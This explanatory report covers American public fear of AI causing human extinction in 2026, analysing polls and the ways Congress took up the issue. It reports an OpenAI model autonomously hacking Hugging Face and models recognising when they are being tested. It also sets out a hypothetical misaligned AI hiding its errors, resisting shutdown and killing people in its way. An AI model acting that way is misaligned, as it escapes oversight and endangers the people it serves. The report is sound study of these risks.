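# Public fear of AI as an extinction threat and its effect on Congress

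## What is the extinction claim, and how does Congress take up an issue?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Some of the scientists and executives who build the most advanced systems take that possibility seriously and have said so publicly since 2023. Members of the US Congress have responded to their warnings with letters, investigations, briefings, hearings and bills.

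The best-known version of the warning, a single sentence, is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

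In September 2026, people inside the AI company Anthropic made the claim far more bluntly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Aligning a system means making it pursue what people intend.

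### What the claim covers

Strictly, the extinction claim is that a future AI system escapes human control and everyone dies as a result. This is easily confused with other ways AI might kill people. If terrorists used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the system would be doing what its users asked, and if a company carelessly leaked a dangerous model, that would be an accident. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, distinguishes both from "rogue AI" and adds a fourth cause, competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. Any of these could in principle end in extinction, and they can combine, as when a company in a race releases a system it cannot control. They need different remedies, though, because keeping weapons recipes away from users would not help control a system that resists correction.

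Job losses and wrong answers are even further from the extinction claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on AI risks, covers each in its own section, separate from loss of control. It uses that term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It also sets aside a slower, "passive" variant, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

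Humanity could lose control of AI without going extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes dystopias and the complete marginalization of humanity among the possible results. Public debate and surveys often fail to distinguish these outcomes from extinction. A much-cited 2023 survey question asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking mostly of a world where people are alive but powerless.

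### The argument and the disagreement

The argument for the strict claim starts with companies trying to build systems that plan, write software and act in the world better than people do. They also use AI to help build the next AI, and this process, called recursive self-improvement, could speed up progress until people can no longer follow it. Developers train a system by rewarding behavior that looks right rather than by programming its goals directly, so it may end up with a different goal from the one they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. A far more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error and resist shutdown, because being corrected or switched off would keep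 it from reaching that goal. If it had access to computers, money and laboratories, it might kill the people in its way, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on the infrastructure they depend on.

People dispute every step of this scenario. The report breaks it into three conditions: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and someone must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Some experts think that AI will never gain the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Others find extinction plausible.

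The evidence about what AI systems can do changed during 2026. In February the report concluded that they could not yet work alone for long enough, or combine the necessary skills reliably enough, to cause a loss of control. By mid-September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its systems had hacked into another AI company on its own, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The break-in fell far short of extinction, but it is a real example of the kind of unrequested act that the extinction argument depends on.

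Nobody can measure the probability, and estimates vary widely. Kauk reports the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to the 2023 question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers range from 0% to 70%. Estimates from well-known individuals vary just as widely in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says 10% to 20%, but also says that anyone who offers such a figure is "just giving you their gut feeling".

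The figures estimate different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other catastrophe. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", with no time frame in Axios's account. A lawmaker would be wrong to quote both as estimates of the same risk.

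Critics also complain that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favor the leading firms. VandeHei and Allen report this charge but doubt it, because dozens of company insiders have told them the same fears in private. Coxon's decision to give up his equity when he left also weighs against the charge. It is decent evidence that he believes what he says, though it doesn't show that he is right.

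### Concern, salience and the policy agenda

Whether the extinction claim matters to Congress depends partly on the public. This report distinguishes concern, salience and the policy agenda. Concern is how worried people say they are about a subject when a pollster asks. Salience is how much the subject matters to them when nobody prompts them, especially when they vote. The policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time.

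Health care shows that concern about an issue can be widespread even when few people name it as the country's most important problem. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, nearly 85% of Americans said they were at least somewhat worried about the availability and cost of health care, more than for any other issue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Healthcare overtakes economy as top voter worry in Gallup poll* (2026). A month earlier, Gallup had asked people to name the country's most important problem. The news report *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) lists the leading answers: government and political leadership with 29%, immigration with 20%, the economy with 11% and inflation with 8%. Health care was not among those four.

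Neither poll measures the agenda. Officials could spend the whole spring on a health bill while voters think about immigration, or ignore health care while 85% of the public worries about it. Measuring the agenda requires looking at how committees and party leaders spend their time.

Many Americans likewise tell pollsters that they fear AI. But just before the November 2026 election, respondents to an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

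A place on the agenda matters because officials must pay attention to a problem before they can act on it. The textbook chapter *Agenda-setting* makes this point about the European Union, and it applies equally in Washington. But reaching the agenda guarantees very little. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it. ABC News reports that "there was little follow up".

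### From a letter to a law

The easiest way for a member of Congress to act on a problem is to write a letter. Any member can send questions to a company and publish them. The company can ignore them unless a committee issues a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents.

Congress does most of its serious work in committees. Its two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, each divide their business among standing committees with their own subjects, or jurisdictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* explains that a newly introduced bill normally goes to the committee whose subject it touches. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. The ranking member, who is the senior member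 of the minority party, may work closely with the chair but does not have that power.

This makes the personal views of a few people matter a great deal. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one ranking member as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." That was in September 2026, when Republicans held both chambers and the ranking members were Democrats. Democrats take over the chairs in January 2027.

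AI also fits badly into the existing committee jurisdictions because it touches commerce, defense, labor and much else. Congress can address this by creating a select committee, which covers a single subject and usually lasts for a limited time. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one for AI in September, and Solender found that some members disliked the idea because the panel might clash with existing committees.

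A committee chair who wants to pursue an issue will often begin with a hearing, a formal session at which witnesses testify for the record. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* describes four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, oversight hearings examine how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings usually look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings let senators question the president's nominees. Hearings are open to the public and the press unless the committee follows set rules to close them. A hearing signals that the committee thinks a subject is worth its time, but the committee does not have to write a bill afterward, and a bill can advance without a hearing.

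A closed briefing is much less formal than a hearing. Experts, officials or company staff tell members or their aides what they know in private, usually without sworn testimony or a published transcript. Participants can speak more frankly, but outsiders have little to check afterward. At a roundtable, members and invited guests discuss a subject together, in public or in private, without a hearing's formal procedure. News reports do not always distinguish among these formats. The private session on AI that House Democrats attended on September 15, 2026, and the expert briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for his colleagues the next day were not committee hearings.

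Counting hearings can also mislead. Over recent decades, party leaders have taken more control of which bills move, and committees have turned to work they can still do by themselves. Hearings unconnected to legislation make up a growing share of committee activity, according to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*. Many hearings on a problem may therefore show real interest among members who have no means of passing a bill.

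If the committee does want a law, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Many bills that get this far go no further because they still need time on the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders, headed by the Speaker, decide which bills get it. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds vote, or have the Rules Committee, which they effectively control, set terms under which a simple majority is enough. Senate leaders have less control because a minority of senators can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, and it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it.

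The Speaker's power was clear in September 2026, when dozens of members were calling for urgent action on AI and the House had four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson chose to bring up a narrow bill on data centers, Solender reported. Later that month Johnson appeared beside President Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

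Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely succeeds, so a president who opposes AI regulation can influence a bill from the start. A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any AI bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

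### Chronology

- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 2024: Schumer's Senate working group recommends at least $32 billion for AI and safeguards.
- September 8, 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI could kill everyone.
- By September 11, 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence.
- By September 15, 2026: Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI over the hacking incident.
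- September 15, 2026: House Democrats gather in private to discuss AI.
- September 29, 2026: Trump hosts AI executives at the White House.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with control to follow in January 2027.

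## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Between 45% and 73% of American adults told pollsters in 2026 that they worry about AI ending humanity or see at least a moderate risk of it. The figure depends heavily on the question. Fewer people chose the strongest answer offered, which drew 17%, 18% and 38% in the three main polls.

Politico published one of these polls on September 16, 2026, days after widely reported warnings from inside the AI industry. Its pollster, Public First, asked how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those polled, 63% saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), while 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

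Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher number, with 73% of respondents very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Roser (2026) gives the exact question in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of surveys for the research site Our World in Data.

The polling company YouGov (2026) got only 45% when it asked in the spring about AI causing the end of the human race. In March it had asked almost the same question about "a technology", without naming AI, and got 41% (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).

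| Poll | Question | Answers | People polled | Total worried or seeing a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15, 2026 (The Express Tribune; Landymore) | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | 2,064 adults, online | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30, 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Adults nationwide | 73% |
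| YouGov, March 31–April 2, 2026 | How concerned, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% | 1,099 adult citizens, online | 45% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | The same outcome, caused by "a technology" | Very 14%, somewhat 26%, not very 26%, not at all 19% | Adults, online | 41% (unrounded sum) |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), also from September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less extreme than ending humanity, so this result shouldn't be grouped with those about extinction.

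### Could the gap be chance?

A poll's sample might include slightly too many worried people by chance. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving a particular answer and n is the number of people polled. For Politico's poll, p is 0.63 and n is 2,064, so the margin is about 0.021, or two percentage points either way.

That slightly overstates the poll's precision. Pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, and uneven weights make the results less precise, as if the sample were smaller. Politico's published margin of 2.2 points is exactly what the formula gives for an evenly split question without allowing for weighting. YouGov does allow for it. Its weights had a standard deviation of 0.809 around an average of one, and the standard correction multiplies the margin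 by √(1 + 0.809²), or 1.29. This raises YouGov's margin from 3.0 to the 3.8 points it published. If Politico's weights were equally uneven, its margin for the 63% would be about 2.7 points.

Sampling error alone can't explain the 18-point difference between Politico and YouGov. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is about 4.7 points for these two. The ten-point difference between Politico and Quinnipiac is also too large. The margin for that comparison would be about four points if Quinnipiac's September sample was similar in size to the 1,397 adults it telephoned for its AI poll in March 2026.

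Poor sampling is a more serious worry than chance error. Roser left out every poll that used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, because such panels can produce very inaccurate results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. YouGov's panel is opt-in. If careless or mischievous members were inflating the fear of extinction, YouGov's figure should be the highest, but it is the lowest. The highest is from Quinnipiac, which calls randomly generated phone numbers.

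Timing explains at most some of the gap. YouGov's 45% dates from the spring, before the September warnings. By September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Even the share among liberals was below Politico's figure for the whole country.

### How the questions differ

The polls also asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and someone who expects humanity to survive could still say yes. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. That is much closer to a strict claim of extinction, and fewer people worry about it.

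The answer options matter too. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding unsure respondents raises YouGov's share from 45% to 54%, so the "not sure" option could account for about nine of the 28 points between the two polls. This assumes that unsure people would have split like everyone else if pushed to answer, which is a guess.

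Politico's 63% majority depends on the 26% who called the risk "moderate", the mildest of the three answers counted. Without them, the figure is 37%. A newspaper could truthfully report from the same data either that most Americans see a risk of AI destroying humanity or that most do not call the risk significant.

Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. "How concerned are you" assumes some concern, whereas YouGov's "if at all" makes it easier to say none. These polls differ in too many other ways to show how much those three words matter. A better check is a question with two opposing answers, because nobody can agree with both. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it, and 33% chose the agents. This suggests that the group whose main fear is the AI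 itself is nearer to a third of the country than to three-quarters, though the 33% is not a count of people who fear extinction.

YouGov's question about "a technology" gives another reason for caution. In its polling, 45% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 41% about a technology doing so. The difference is within the margin of error, but the broader question should have scored well above the narrower one, because "a technology" covers AI as well as other threats such as nuclear weapons. People seem to react to the thing a pollster names more than they consider everything it covers.

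### Is the fear growing?

General unease about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023, years before the warnings of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed within two points of that level and was 52% again in June 2026. Excitement kept falling, from 15% in 2022 to 9%.

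Fear of extinction has changed less steadily. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By November of that year, the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 36% in a late 2024 survey. The 45% in spring 2026 is therefore about the same as three years earlier. Both the fall and the rise are too large for sampling error to explain easily.

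Evidence on whether concern about AI grew after the September warnings is mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on polling from September 18 to 21, reports a rapid increase. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from 55% in March. Both findings can be true, because a person can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their mind about chatbots at work.

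Roser compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used random samples, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap varied with the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, leaving fewer people on either side. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

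### Party, age, gender and use

In 2023, YouGov found that similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) feared that AI could cause human extinction. By September 2026, the share had risen 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, so any overall increase since 2023 came mostly from the left.

The party gap varies in other polls. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The 17% who were "almost certain" were split evenly between the two groups. The gap was much wider when YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling them very serious.

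A plausible cause is that people take cues from their own party's leaders. Trump has played down the danger, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a reversal that fits this explanation. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Both groups were judging the same technology, but the White House had changed hands in between. Still, polls like these can't rule out other causes, such as liberals' dislike of the companies involved.

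Despite these shifts, the parties remain fairly close on AI. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it. A Republican member of Congress who takes the risk of extinction seriously shares a concern about AI with many of the party's voters, even if the president does not share it.

Most data on age and gender are about AI in general rather than extinction. In YouGov's spring poll, half of women and 40% of men expected AI to affect society negatively, and 27% of women and 19% of men said it scared them. Among people aged 65 and over, 53% said they were concerned about advances in AI, compared with 39% of adults under 30. Each age group had only 200 to 300 people, so small differences between them mean little. Younger adults may be catching up with older ones, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*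 (2026) shows their worry rising and their excitement falling.

Using AI doesn't seem to stop people worrying about it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users are worried about it. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. That may reflect what they know, or people who already find AI alarming may read more about it. Men use AI more than women, at least for some purposes. In June 2025 YouGov found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help them write code. So if familiarity does increase fear of extinction, the effect isn't large enough to make men more pessimistic than women about AI overall.

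### Extinction compared with other worries

In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov also asked about 15 other possible results of AI, using the same scale as for the end of the human race. Each of the 15 concerned more people than the end of the human race did. The table shows some of them.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
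| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

The comparison is imperfect because each person saw a random ten of the 15 items and answered the extinction question separately. But the 20-point gap between extinction and the lowest of the others is too wide for that to matter much.

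The second line of the table shows that 57% of people are very concerned about losing oversight of decisions. That is far less severe than extinction, but it resembles the early stages of loss of control. A politician who talked about keeping humans in charge would have a far larger audience than one who talked about extinction.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. That fits the high ranking of deepfakes and propaganda in YouGov's list, since both need someone to make them. Voters who worry mainly about misuse might be satisfied with rules on who can use AI and for what.

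AI is one of several possible causes of extinction that people worry about. In August, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes, and the most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). In YouGov's 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes worried more Americans than AI did.

### How likely, and how soon?

Concern is a poor guide to how likely people think something is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% can reasonably be very concerned because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 30% may have decided not to worry. Quinnipiac's 73% may therefore leave out some people of the second sort, who might well answer "not so concerned".

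The research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so half of the respondents gave that figure or higher. A large group thinks extinction is very unlikely, and the other respondents' estimates vary widely. For comparison, the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%, even though that question also covered permanent disempowerment.

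Fewer people think extinction is likely than say they are concerned about it. In a mid-2026 poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, about a quarter thought extinction was likely. That is probably the best single estimate of how many Americans believe AI will end humanity, rather than fear that it might. It is fairly close to the 37% in Politico's poll who chose "significant" or "almost certain", given that a significant risk can still be unlikely.

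None of this shows when people expect it to happen. The 2100 horizon covers both a disaster within five years and one that today's adults will not live to see. YouGov's spring poll offers a clue, because it asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work today and how it will compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better and 37% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research the figures were 26% and 28%, and for translation they fell from 47% to 45%.

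The public expects AI to improve very little in ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument that AI could cause extinction, which depends on systems far more capable than today's. When asked the vaguer question of whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than humans, 54% of the same people thought this was at least somewhat likely or had already happened. Many people seem to have accepted a general idea of dangerous, superhuman AI without forming a view of how or when it would arrive.

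A belief like that can change easily. Extinction concern in YouGov's series fell by ten points between 2023 and late 2024 and then regained nine, and nearly a fifth of respondents in the latest full result were not sure. Concern could rise or fall again depending on events.

### What people want done

Opinion is firmer on the pace of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly.

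This preference predates the warnings of September 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) described a poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions offered two opposing answers, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the results. But both also make caution sound attractive, since few people would say they favor mistakes.

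Support for a complete halt depends on which other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico offered only a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Some of those people would presumably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is the most accurate short description of public opinion.

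The broadest support is for outside checks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Including the slowdown in the question makes the support more convincing, although most respondents apparently wouldn't mind slower development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is the main reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

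Independence probably appeals to people because they have so little faith in the companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can believe these leaders when they call their products dangerous and still not want them to decide what to do about it. About half of Politico's respondents consider the leaders' warnings of catastrophe sincere, while 26% think they are marketing.

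Party differences over AI policy are modest, except on a pause. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation of AI. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters favored a pause and 28% wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. But Fox News found no consensus among voters on who should regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll few Americans thought either party would handle it better than the other.

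## How did the fear spread beyond the technology industry?

For decades, the warning that AI could kill everyone circulated mainly among specialists. Technology executives endorsed it in 2023, and in 2025 campaigners recruited clergy, celebrities and political commentators to repeat it. During 2026, a real incident and a resignation brought it to the attention of people who do not normally follow AI.

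### Early books, a pause letter and one sentence

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and famous readers such as Elon Musk passed it on. But nobody had built such a machine, so people outside the field had little need to act on the warnings.

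After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could try the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models. O'Brien (2025) recalls in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that none of the major companies paused, and that Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company. The letter was only partly about extinction. Many people didn't expect a pause but signed because they thought companies were releasing powerful systems too quickly.

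Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI appeared at the end of that month, signed by scientists and heads of leading AI companies.

The two open letters received heavy news coverage, but few people seem to have searched for more information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. General unease about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT was released in the same period and may explain more of the rise than the letters do.

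### A book and an unlikely coalition

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote a version of the argument for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on September 16. They argue that the race to build superhuman AI has put humanity on a path to extinction, but that people can still change course. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The publisher advertises the book as an instant New York Times bestseller.

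MIRI treated the book's launch as a campaign. Its *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions, help with running the groups and possibly free copies. Sales figures don't measure how many readers changed their minds, since people who already worried about AI were probably the most eager to buy the book.

Five weeks later, on October 22, the Future of Life Institute released a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. The newer names included Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and two conservative commentators, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. O'Brien reports that the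 organizers wanted Bannon and Beck to appeal to President Trump's political movement while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI.

Religious leaders also signed. The institute's own account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and Kim objected to racing ahead without "morally informed parameters". Neither argument depends on a probability of extinction, so both may be easier to use in a church than Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

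The preamble also made it easy to sign for different reasons. It lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security risks before "potential human extinction", so a signature from Bannon or will.i.am doesn't establish that either expects AI to kill everyone. Still, the coalition was broad. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone mainstream.

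Tegmark also overstated the findings of a poll. The institute released a poll in which 5% of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development. In the announcement, Tegmark presented this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The other 95% may have wanted many different things, and some may have had no opinion.

### Three events in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

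A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that work. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter had 1,134 signatories when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it.

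The statement is cautiously worded and doesn't mention extinction. The employees wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down later, and The Next Web stresses that they were not asking anyone to do so yet. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive.

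On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also addressed the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, writing that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose words for the press that "sound sensible".

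Coxon was more measured in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to eventually make companies cut corners. He was also troubled that models now recognize when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

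Hubinger, a senior employee who was staying, backed Coxon's claim in a reply and gave an estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed it, writing in a personal capacity. In general, Marks wrote, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He explained that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He said existing methods can nudge an AI system toward better behavior, but nothing can reliably align it. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to build systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors.

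The writer Cal Newport thought these replies were worse than the resignation. He noted that people leaving AI companies had made alarming claims before, but now the head of alignment science was publicly agreeing.

### Who carried the message

Broadcasters took the story to people who don't read AI researchers' posts. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) appeared the day after Coxon's post, and Coxon soon appeared on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360*. Comic Sands, a site that mostly covers celebrities and viral posts, also ran a story, *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), which called the post an "alarming rant".

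Some outlets simplified the message. ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN report about the July letter under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which is stronger than the text supports. The editors may still have been right about the mood. Marks, who signed the letter, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent.

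Online video had already brought the subject to a younger audience. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is long and technical, but YouTube creators retold it to millions of viewers.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders presented the warnings as an admission by the industry, saying that company leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams covered Coxon's warning as a story about Congress's failure to restrain powerful companies. An audience that already distrusts corporations can easily accept the claim that AI firms endanger everyone for profit.

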